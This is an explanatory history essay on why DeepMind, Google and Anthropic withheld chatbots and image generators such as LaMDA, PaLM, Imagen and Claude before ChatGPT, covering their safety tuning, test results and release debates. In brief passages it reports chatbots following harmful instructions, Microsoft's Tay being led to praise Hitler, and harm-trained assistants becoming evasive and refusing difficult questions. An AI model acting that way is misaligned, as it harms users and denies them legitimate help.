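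When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it warned of similar faults, including that the chatbot sometimes wrote convincing but false answers, followed harmful instructions or showed bias. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "very much a research release", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. Both companies regarded their chatbots as flawed research systems, but DeepMind treated the flaws as a reason to wait, while OpenAI wanted the public's help in finding those it had missed. OpenAI also used a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content.

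The two companies had also trained their chatbots in similar ways. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT as for InstructGPT, but added example conversations to the training data. Sparrow's main additions were the separate rule model and web search. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported that ChatGPT had no internet access at launch and therefore turned down questions about current events. The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepMind's Sparrow vs OpenAI's ChatGPT* argued that search would make Sparrow the better source of information, all else being equal, but the two chatbots also had different underlying models and training data.

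No published test settles the question. OpenAI's launch post gives no error rates to compare with Sparrow's, and the 8% figure applies to DeepMind's own rules and participants. DeepMind did publish the 200 conversations from its check of factual accuracy, half of them with Sparrow, so outsiders could read more than a few chosen samples. But they could not put the same questions to both chatbots, or find out how Sparrow would have coped with millions of users who had not signed up for a study. It is also unknown whether people would have preferred Sparrow's short, sourced answers to a chatbot that would also write poems.

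## Google's chatbots Meena and LaMDA

Google's laboratory Google Brain described a working chatbot, Meena, in January 2020, more than two and a half years before DeepMind announced Sparrow. It then built a much larger successor, LaMDA, which Google demonstrated in May 2021 and documented in a paper in January 2022. Some of the people who built these systems pressed the company to let outsiders use them, but before ChatGPT came out, Google released only a phone app with three narrow LaMDA demos.

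### Meena

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started Meena as a side project around 2018, according to a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article that also ran on Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. By 2020 Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, 1.7 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-2, and Google had trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. For each reply, the system generated 20 candidates and picked the model's most probable one. Filters removed candidates that repeated an earlier part of the conversation or looked offensive.

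Chatbots of the time often produced nonsense, or avoided it by being vague. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) therefore had crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but could follow almost any remark, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, so dull programs would have scored well without the check for specificity.

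The average of the two percentages was 79% for Meena, 86% for people talking to each other and 56% for the best other chatbot in the study. Scores rose almost linearly as versions of Meena got better at predicting real conversations, so the researchers thought that further improvement in prediction might bring a chatbot up to the human score. The results for Meena came from 100 conversations, and the score did not separately measure harm or factual accuracy.

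Google published the paper on Meena and a set of conversations, but not the chatbot itself. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) explained in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that the company was not offering an outside demo because of safety and bias challenges. They added that Google was weighing the risks and benefits of sharing the weights, and might share them within months to help other researchers. Google never released the weights publicly.

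Meena's team had wanted to release it, even if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until 2020, told the Journal that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had announced these principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project.

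### LaMDA's first appearance

Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped develop the Transformer, the model design behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference on 18 May 2021. The audience heard recordings of two conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared the recordings only days before. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that Pichai praised the model but called it early research that "doesn't get everything right". LaMDA was not yet part of any product, but according to 9to5Google, the company meant to use it eventually in its voice assistant, search engine and office software.

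Two Google vice-presidents wrote in an accompanying post, Google's *LaMDA*, that a language model can absorb biases, imitate hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and that people can misuse even a model trained on carefully vetted text. They called minimising these risks the company's "highest priority" and promised to keep scrutinising LaMDA as Google brought conversational abilities into its products. They gave no date for adding these abilities and did not mention a public demo.

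### What Google measured

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models. The largest had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and a reported training compute of 3.55 × 10²³ operations. That is about an eighth more than GPT-3's, though well below Gopher's, so LaMDA was a frontier-class model by compute.

LaMDA's training dataset held 2.81 trillion tokens, twice as many as Chinchilla's, and half of it was discussion from public forums. But the model cannot have trained on all of it. One pass would have taken 6 × (137 × 10⁹) × (2.81 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than six times the compute Google reported. The reported compute was enough for about 430 billion tokens.

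Google judged LaMDA on quality, safety and groundedness. For quality, it kept the Meena study's two questions, whether a reply was sensible and whether it was specific, and added a third, whether it was interesting. If someone asks how to throw a ball, the answer "pick it up and then throw it" is sensible and specific but not very interesting. Five crowdworkers rated each reply, and at least three had to say yes for it to count as sensible, specific or interesting.

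The safety rules came from Google's AI principles. A reply failed if it promoted violence or self-harm, insulted a social group or spread dangerous misinformation. It also failed if it gave medical or financial advice, or took a position for or against a political party. Three crowdworkers checked each reply, and at least two had to clear it on every rule.

Among replies that make claims about the outside world, groundedness is the percentage whose claims an authoritative source supports. "Rafael Nadal is the winner of Roland Garros 2020" counts as grounded, while "That's a great idea" is excluded from the calculation. A related measure, informativeness, is the percentage of all replies that contain supported information, so small talk lowers it. As with Sparrow, a supported reply could still be false.

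### How crowdworkers' ratings changed the replies

Google used the ratings to train LaMDA to judge its own drafts. The procedure for quality and safety had four steps:

1. Crowdworkers and Google employees held conversations with an unfiltered version of the chatbot. They had about 8,000 for the safety data, some ordinary, some on sensitive topics and some meant to provoke a bad reply. Other crowdworkers rated the replies, and about 14% of the 48,348 in the safety set were unsafe.
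2. Google trained LaMDA further to predict these ratings. The same model could now write a reply and estimate how likely people were to find it safe, sensible, specific or interesting.
3. Google ran these estimates over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training data, kept the best 800,000, and trained LaMDA to write like them.
4. In use, LaMDA wrote several candidate replies. The system discarded those with a predicted safety below a set threshold and showed the one with the highest quality score.

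The quality score gives extra weight to making sense:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the predicted probability that raters would say yes. If a vague reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and a livelier one has 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, the vague reply scores 3.1 and the livelier one 3.3. The system therefore picks the livelier reply, even though it is more likely to be nonsense.

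This method used no reinforcement learning, unlike OpenAI's method for InstructGPT and DeepMind's for Sparrow. It also enforced rules more strictly than Sparrow's scoring formula, which could choose a reply that people were likely to prefer even if it probably broke a rule. LaMDA's safety threshold removed such replies before ranking, if the model predicted their safety correctly.

Google dealt with groundedness separately. In 4,000 conversations, crowdworkers looked up the chatbot's factual claims, then rewrote its replies to match what they found and added web addresses. LaMDA learned to imitate the crowdworkers, and could send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator and revise its draft before the user saw it. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who belonged to an earlier generation. Two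 searches found no support for this claim. The final reply instead mentioned her background in Japanese flower arrangement and linked to a gallery's website.

### How close LaMDA came to human level

The results for the largest model show what each stage of tuning added:

| Replies that were (%) | Before tuning | After quality and safety tuning | Finished LaMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
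| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Grounded | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |
| Informative | 41.3 | 50.5 | 62.3 |

Tuning improved safety far more than increasing the model's size did. Before tuning, the two-billion-parameter version scored 84.8% on safety, not far below the largest model's 88.0%. After tuning, it scored 93.8%. When someone asked how to poison a girlfriend, the untuned model discussed how hard poisoning is to prove, while LaMDA told the user not to do it. Tuning did not improve every answer, however. When a tester claimed to feel depressed and asked what to do, LaMDA suggested watching stand-up comedy on Netflix or YouTube, whereas the untuned model had recommended taking a walk, then calling a friend, and seeing a psychiatrist if that did not help.

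For comparison, Google had crowdworkers write replies to a sample of the test conversations, using search tools as needed. Thoppilan and colleagues charted these human scores without printing the figures, so the exact gaps are hard to state. LaMDA beat the crowdworkers on interestingness and almost matched them on several other measures, but was still far behind on safety and groundedness. It was more informative than people without search tools but much less informative than people with them.

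The Meena study provides a rough human benchmark for two of the measures. On the same set of 1,477 short conversations, people scored 94% for making sense and 69% for being specific. LaMDA scored 92.3% and 79.0%, slightly below people on sense and well above them on specificity. But Google collected new human replies for the LaMDA study and told the writers to be specific and interesting, so the older scores probably understate the standard LaMDA had to match. The researchers acknowledged that even the new standard was weak, because the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write good replies.

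No such older figures exist for safety and groundedness, so these results can only be compared with a perfect score. About one reply in 21 still broke a safety rule, and more than a quarter of the replies with factual claims lacked support. Ordinary users would probably have seen fewer violations, because the safety test used conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) note in *LaMDA*, a summary for Google's research blog, that the tests for both measures were especially difficult.

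LaMDA also made mistakes in conversations outside the safety test. Google had it play Mount Everest to teach facts about the mountain. Crowdworkers found 65% of its messages helpful, compared with 18% for the untuned model, but about 30% contained facts that no known source supported. In another conversation, LaMDA correctly denied that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon, then said he had brought back Moon rocks.

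Thoppilan and colleagues called LaMDA "a recipe" for later versions that might be ready for products, and did not say that Google had decided to withhold it. They described several obstacles. Most testers found common faults but missed rare ones, which could be more serious. The participants all lived in the United States, and the safety rules suited American society, so using LaMDA worldwide would need more work. People might also use it to impersonate someone, or attribute a personality to it even when they knew it was a machine. Cheng and Thoppilan called the work on measuring safety "very early". These are reasons to delay a global product, but weaker reasons to avoid a small trial, which could have helped Google find the rare faults.

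### The dispute inside Google

By the time the paper appeared, De Freitas and Shazeer had left. According to the Journal's sources, they had told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would transform how people searched the internet and used computers. They had urged Google to give outside researchers access, tried to build LaMDA into the company's voice assistant, and later asked for a public demo. Executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once because the chatbot did not meet Google's safety and fairness standards for AI systems.

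Google also considered using LaMDA in Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, mostly for simple tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA by testing its answers to users' questions, but executives still did not approve a public demo.

Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay and continue working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. The company's software for creating and talking to role-playing chatbots came out in 2022. Shazeer said in a video interview posted in January 2023 that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

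Most of this Fox Business account relies on unnamed sources. Nemade, the main named source, had stopped working on the chatbot in 2020, before the researchers left. De Freitas and Shazeer, who by then were running a company with a similar product, declined to be interviewed. However, a Google spokesman confirmed the central point, saying that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years". He called the researchers' work interesting but said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people could safely use every day.

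LaMDA's test results support Google's view of its reliability. They are less relevant to the request to admit outside researchers, who would have expected errors and could have studied them. Google had considered sharing Meena for that purpose in 2020. Researchers might still have embarrassed Google by publishing LaMDA's worst replies, and Google had reasons to worry about that.

Some Google employees feared a repeat of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users got it to express support for Hitler. A dispute over a paper on the risks of language models had also damaged Google's standing. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at the company, said in late 2020 that Google had fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said her research was not rigorous enough.

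### AI Test Kitchen

Google let some of the public try LaMDA in 2022, through an app called AI Test Kitchen. It presented the app in May at its annual conference, together with an improved model, LaMDA 2. By late August it had opened the app to people outside the company, as *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022) reports. Would-be users had to register their interest, and Google admitted them gradually. In October Google (2022) extended the invitation to New Zealand, on Android phones and iPhones. The app offered three demos:

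- In "Imagine It", the user named a place or chose a scene, and LaMDA described it. In Engadget's *Google’s AI Test Kitchen lets you experiment with its natural language model*, the example is the deepest part of the ocean, for which LaMDA wrote about a submarine in the Mariana Trench. The user could then pick from a few automatically generated questions.
- "List It" broke a goal into smaller tasks. For someone starting a garden, LaMDA suggested choosing a style, planting seeds, watering and controlling pests. The user could break each task down further.
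- "Talk About It" was a conversation about dogs. Its purpose was to show that LaMDA could stay on a subject, and it might open with a question about why dogs like to play fetch.

Users could rate the replies. Pichai warned at the conference that the model might still produce offensive text, according to 9to5Google. But he also said, "To make progress, we need people to experience the technology and provide feedback," BigDATAwire reported.

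OpenAI gave much the same reason for releasing ChatGPT six months later, but it let users type almost any request. AI Test Kitchen limited users to tasks that Google had chosen, such as a conversation about dogs, so they could not get help with an essay or computer code. The restrictions reduced the risk of a scandal, but they also kept Google from learning much about how the public would use a general chatbot or which requests would cause trouble.

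Google may have planned a bigger release that year. In 2022 it fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer, after he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. Google said his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its data security rules. Lemoine told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at the May conference, but dropped the plan when his conclusions began to cause controversy internally. The Journal cites only Lemoine, who was in conflict with his former employer. If his account is right, the plan must have gone beyond AI Test Kitchen, which Google did announce at the conference.

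### What executives said once ChatGPT was out

In early December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch, Google employees asked the company's leaders about LaMDA at an all-hands meeting, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022). One popular question was whether Google had missed an opportunity, "considering we've had Lamda for a while". Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt the company more, because people have to be able to trust its answers. Billions of people used Google's search engine, while ChatGPT had just passed one million users.

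Dean acknowledged that ChatGPT met a need people seemed to have, but said such models had problems. According to Entrepreneur, he said Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". He also said the company definitely wanted to put language models into real products. Gizmodo took the remarks to mean that Google would not rush to release its models. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reported that another senior executive, James Manyika, spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" at a conference the same month.

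Google's emphasis shifted between 2020 and 2022. In January 2020, it cited safety and bias as its reasons for not offering a demo of Meena. In May 2021, it wrote mainly about bias, hateful speech and misuse, and said it also cared about accuracy. At the December 2022 meeting, Pichai and Dean stressed accuracy, users' trust and the company's reputation.

These reasons are compatible, since a false or bigoted reply could harm both the user and Google's reputation. But the reputational argument depends on who releases a model as well as on how good it is. By Dean's reasoning, it could be acceptable for a startup to release a chatbot that Google should hold back. De Freitas and Shazeer had concluded something similar when they left. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives had worried about Google's search advertising as well as its reputation, a concern that does not appear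 in the published remarks from the meeting.

Google's explanation changed again in February 2023, as it prepared to release Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA's technology. Pichai told employees in an email that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned users' trust over time. This made the delay sound like normal product development, although executives had refused even limited access in 2020 and 2021.

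Google told the Journal that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect because there was now so much public excitement about chatbots. LaMDA may also have come closer to Google's standards by then, since Google said it had made the model safer and more accurate over the years. None of Google's explanations from 2020 to early 2023 presented withholding as a way to avoid a race with other developers.

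## Google's PaLM and Imagen

Google announced two more models in 2022 that the public could not use. PaLM, announced in April, was its largest language model, and Imagen, announced in May, made images from written descriptions. Google said little about why it withheld PaLM, but Imagen's developers explained their reasons in writing. Three months after Imagen was announced, another company released a similar image generator with its weights, which limited what Google could prevent by withholding Imagen.

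### PaLM

PaLM, short for Pathways Language Model, had 540 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as LaMDA. Google had trained it on 780 billion tokens, according to Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’* (2022). The usual formula gives its training compute:

6 × (540 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is eight times GPT-3's compute and about three times that of Megatron-Turing NLG. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's announcement of 4 April, reported these results:

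- **English language tasks.** PaLM beat earlier large models, including GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 standard tests.
- **BIG-bench.** On 58 varied tasks, with five examples in each prompt, PaLM did better than the average person who had tried them.
- **School mathematics.** PaLM solved 58% of the word problems in a test called GSM8K. The previous record was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on 7,500 such problems and combined with a calculator and a program for checking answers. Children aged 9 to 12 solve about 60%.
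- **Computer code.** A version with extra training on Python code repaired 82.1% of a set of faulty programs so that they would compile. The previous best was 71.7%.

PaLM's mathematics result depended on both scale and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show the intermediate steps as well as the answer. The model then writes out its own steps before answering. DeepMind's researchers had doubted that scale alone would bring breakthroughs on some mathematical problems.

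PaLM took a lot of compute to reach this performance. Google trained it on only 1.4 tokens of text per parameter. DeepMind published its advice to use about 20 only days before PaLM was announced, too late to change such a large training run. DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of 1.92 for PaLM, only slightly better than Chinchilla's 1.94, although PaLM used more than four times the compute. With PaLM's compute, a model with about 145 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.89. These figures are rough because DeepMind fitted the formula to its own training text.

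Google is not known to have given the public access to PaLM before it opened an API in 2023. Narang and Chowdhery did not offer a demo or explain the lack of one. They wrote that the accompanying paper examined biases and risks in the training data and the model's output, and that judging possible harms would also require analysing the particular field and task. They said research into protecting against malicious use was continuing. DeepMind had given much the same advice in its model cards.

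Cost may have been one reason Google withheld PaLM. The model's weights take up about 1,080 gigabytes at two bytes each, and it needs nearly eight times as much computation per word as Chinchilla. A free public service would have been expensive to run, but Narang and Chowdhery did not mention the expense.

### How Imagen worked

Imagen is a diffusion model. During training, the computer adds random noise to images, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the user's description.

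In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues describe Imagen, a system with three stages. T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion parameters, first turns a text description into numbers. A diffusion model with two billion parameters then makes an image of 64 × 64 pixels, and two smaller models enlarge it to 256 × 256 and finally 1,024 × 1,024. Google had trained T5 on text alone and left its weights unchanged, but using a larger language model improved the images more than using a larger diffusion model.

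To make the image follow the description, Imagen estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the description and once without it, and combines the two:

noise estimate = w × (estimate with the description) + (1 − w) × (estimate without it)

Setting w to 3 triples the difference that the description makes. High values of w produced images that matched the description well but looked garish, so the researchers invented a way to correct this by rescaling the pixel values at each step.

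The usual measure of image quality was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better. Imagen scored 7.27, compared with 10.39 for DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had presented in April. When viewers had to choose the more realistic of an Imagen picture and a real photograph, they chose the Imagen picture about 39% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. The figure rose to about 44% for pictures without people.

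### The reasons for withholding Imagen

Saharia and colleagues released neither the code nor a public demo, and gave three main reasons:

- **Misuse.** People could use an image generator for harassment or to spread misinformation.
- **Training data.** Imagen had learned from about 860 million captioned images, many of them from the web. Google had filtered part of this collection to remove pornography and toxic language. But nearly half came from LAION-400M, a public dataset in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.
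- **Output.** In small internal tests, Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to match occupations with Western gender stereotypes. The researchers also found biases in pictures of activities, events and objects.

Google Research concluded that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time". On the project's website, *Imagen*, it wrote that it would not release the model for public use "without further safeguards in place". It also planned to look for a form of release that would let outsiders audit such models without giving everyone unrestricted access.

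This explanation is much fuller than anything DeepMind published about Gopher or Chinchilla, but its three reasons support different decisions. Code contains no stereotypes, so only the risk of misuse is clearly a reason to withhold it. Flawed training data is a weaker argument against a small trial for outside auditors than against a public product, as was true of LaMDA's faults. Saharia and colleagues gave no figures for bias and left a thorough study for later, so readers could not tell whether Imagen was more biased than DALL-E 2, which outsiders were already using.

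In June 2022, Google described another image generator, Parti, which worked like a language model. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that Parti represented a picture as 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 and predicted them one after another. With 20 billion parameters, it scored 7.23 on FID, almost the same as Imagen. Google withheld the model, its code and its data, citing bias and the risk of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. The researchers did not intend Parti for pictures of people, and many of their published examples show animals instead.

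Parti also shows that a developer's choices affect whether a model is fit for release. Yu and colleagues had filtered their main training data heavily to keep out explicit images, then later added LAION-400M. This improved Parti's performance, but the model began to produce explicit images in some situations. Google could have removed one reason for withholding the model by training a somewhat weaker one on cleaner data.

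### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI had similar concerns about DALL-E 2 but gave people access gradually, starting with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in April 2022. By 18 May, users had made more than three million images, and OpenAI started to admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list (Jang, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). In July it began inviting another million people, who received some free credits and could buy more (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*). It dropped the waiting list in September, when 1.5 million users were making two million images a day (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022).

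OpenAI kept the weights, so it could filter requests, check images and close accounts. It asked its early users not to share realistic pictures of faces. Its systems or users flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of these as violations, or fewer than 15 per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. The rate is weak evidence of how the general public would behave, because OpenAI had selected these users, and it excludes undetected violations. But OpenAI credited real-world use with improving its filters.

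Unlike Google, the startup Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion to everyone on 22 August 2022 (Willison 2022), after copies had leaked. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* states that the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on a good home computer. The licence allowed commercial use and made users responsible for acting ethically and legally, although the model card on Hugging Face described the model as intended only for research. Stability AI included a filter for unwanted images that users could adjust or turn off.

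| | Imagen | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google | OpenAI | Stability AI, with academic researchers |
| Announced | May 2022 | April 2022 | August 2022 |
| Public access at the end of September 2022 | None | Anyone could sign up | Anyone could download the weights |
| Main protection against misuse | No outside users | Filters, monitoring and account closures | Licence terms and an optional filter |

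People soon misused Stable Diffusion. The OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022) describes fake nude pictures of celebrities and realistic fake photographs. Reddit banned several forums that were sharing such material. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew pointed out in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that people could also train the model further on three to five pictures of a particular person and then generate new images of that person. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive images.

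Later in 2022, Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said that an open model that could depict both children and explicit content could be used to make child abuse images, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. But the company could not recall the copies of version 1 that people had already downloaded.

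### What withholding Imagen could still prevent

Until August 2022, anyone who wanted to fake a photograph with one of the best image generators could not use Imagen and had to get past OpenAI's filters to use DALL-E 2. Once people could run Stable Diffusion at home, Google could no longer prevent this kind of misuse by withholding Imagen. It could only avoid contributing to the misuse and deny abusers any advantage Imagen had in quality. The risk of stereotypes remained a stronger reason to withhold Imagen, because Google still decided which images its own products showed users.

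Casper and colleagues thought OpenAI shared the blame for Stable Diffusion. OpenAI had carefully limited access to DALL-E 2, but it had also shown that such a model was possible and published many details of how it worked. Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 had been a main source of inspiration. Casper and colleagues thought that publishing a model's training details cancels out any limits on access to it. They accepted that open image generators were probably inevitable, but argued that a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers more time.

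The same criticism applies to Google. Saharia and colleagues withheld Imagen's code but published its design, its training settings and sample code for their new technique. Stable Diffusion's developers used some of this published material. In the *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card*, Rombach and Esser credit the Imagen paper with the idea of using a ready-made text encoder unchanged. They used CLIP, which OpenAI had made public, as their encoder.

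It is uncertain how much difference Google would have made by keeping the Imagen paper secret. Researchers published latent diffusion, the basic design of Stable Diffusion, in December 2021, before DALL-E 2 or Imagen was public. Stability AI could therefore probably have built an open image generator without Google's paper, though perhaps a weaker or later one.

In April 2023, DeepFloyd, a laboratory belonging to Stability AI, released IF, a closer copy of Imagen. *IF by DeepFloyd Lab* (Willison, 2023) describes the model as based on the Imagen paper. IF had the same three stages and used a version of the same T5-XXL text encoder, which Google had made public. Stability AI reported an FID of 6.66, better than Imagen's 7.27, although FID does not always match people's judgement of quality. Researchers could download the first two stages and enlarge the images with another program, so outsiders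 had a model of this design less than a year after Google withheld Imagen.

### Watching others get the attention

Google first offered a small part of Imagen in November 2022. 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories co-written* (2022) reported that two demos would soon join the LaMDA demos in the company's test app. Users would design a city in City Dreamer and a monster in Wobble. Gizmodo called these "extremely limited use cases". The demos also suited the concerns in the Imagen paper, since neither was meant for pictures of people.

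That month, the Associated Press interviewed Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google. O'Brien (2023) later reported in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* that Ghahramani did not want people to be able to "produce stuff en masse without any controls", and did not think it would be responsible for Google to lead the way in this. Stable Diffusion had already made it possible, so his argument was more about Google's own conduct than about preventing harm. It also left out OpenAI's middle course with DALL-E 2, which was open to the public but had controls.

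In the interview, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ghahramani playfully admitted that the excitement over products such as DALL-E was "a little bit annoying sometimes", because Google had developed much of the technology. He said that Google was not looking for "likes" and clicks, and pointed to the research it had published for others to build on.

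## Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, in 2022 and kept it from the public until March 2023. Its leaders have since said that they feared setting off a race between AI developers. Neither DeepMind nor Google gave this reason at the time for withholding its models. But all of Anthropic's known explanations date from after ChatGPT's launch, and they differ on what the company was worried about and how firm its decision was.

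Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice-president for research. He and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year (Perrigo, *Inside Anthropic*, Time, 2024). They wanted to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that smaller models are not enough because the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and because some safety methods work only on large models.

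Anthropic therefore meant to build frontier models but was less sure about selling them. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the founders that Anthropic later published, one founder recalled arguing for a non-profit devoted to safety research.

### When Claude existed

In its 2023 post, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Perrigo writes that training ended in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release, which would be late August. He reports that the chatbot was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before.

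Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and first author of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, gave two more dates in a video interview, Y Combinator's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025). According to an automatic transcript, InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, he first said that Anthropic had a version of Claude "maybe nine months" before ChatGPT, which would be around the beginning of March 2022. Moments later, he agreed that the events took place in the summer.

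These dates may refer to different stages of the same work. Developers often train an assistant in several rounds, so Anthropic could have had a first version in spring and a much better chatbot by August. But none of the three accounts explains the difference, and Brown was speaking from memory three years later.

How long Anthropic withheld Claude depends on the starting date used. In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company had delayed the release by "roughly six months". That fits a chatbot finished in late August 2022 and launched in March 2023. Counting from spring 2022, the delay was between nine months and a year. Whichever starting date is used, Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

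### What Anthropic's assistants could do

Anthropic has not published the first Claude's size, training compute or test results, so outsiders cannot use the usual measures to tell whether it was frontier-class. The evidence that it was comes from Anthropic itself, including Amodei's impression of its power and the 2023 post, which implies that Claude had been well ahead of publicly available systems.

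Two research papers from 2022 give a better idea of what Anthropic could build, though neither identifies its models as Claude. In April the company published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its largest model had 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3. Anthropic trained it with RLHF, much as OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, but collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task, such as editing documents or discussing plans, and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In others, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of two. Anthropic repeated the process with the improved assistant about once a week.

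Crowdworkers preferred the best version's replies to those of professional writers slightly more than half the time. The researchers also found that the two goals conflicted, because a model that learned to avoid harm could become evasive and refuse to engage with a difficult question. This assistant was closer in purpose to ChatGPT than DeepMind's Sparrow was, because DeepMind had trained Sparrow mainly to answer factual questions.

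The second paper, *Constitutional AI*, came out in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It describes a way to replace most of the human judgements about harm with a short list of written principles. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer using a principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better, and Anthropic used these choices instead of crowdworkers' choices in reinforcement learning. In *Building Anthropic*, one founder recalled that early versions of the method were complicated. The team simplified it by making use of language models' skill at multiple-choice questions.

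The resulting assistant tended to explain its objections to a request instead of evading the request. By late 2022, Anthropic could make a general assistant and had a method for reducing its harmful answers. It is unclear how much of this went into the summer 2022 version of Claude.

Jack Clark, another co-founder, gave the US Senate a small demonstration of an Anthropic model on 29 September 2022. In the last footnote of *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2022), he disclosed that an Anthropic model, which he did not name, had written the conclusion, apart from some specific language he had added and a few words he had changed. The conclusion thanks the committee, supports funding for its programmes and repeats two of his recommendations. It shows that Anthropic had a model that could write fluent official prose, but it is weak evidence of a lead over other developers, because customers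 were already using GPT-3 to write similar text.

### A trial in Slack

Some outsiders used Claude before its launch. Brown says in the InfoCaptor transcript that Anthropic built a version for Slack, the workplace messaging service. His interviewers, from the startup investor Y Combinator, remembered having it in their own Slack and a colleague adding people to it. This was a trial with invited testers, so Claude was withheld from the public but not secret. The number of testers and what Anthropic learned from them are not known.

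News of Claude could also spread through the trial, and a rumour later circulated linking Claude to OpenAI's reasons for launching ChatGPT. Even a small demonstration carried some risk for a company trying to avoid a race, because a competitor that heard about an impressive chatbot might hurry to release its own.

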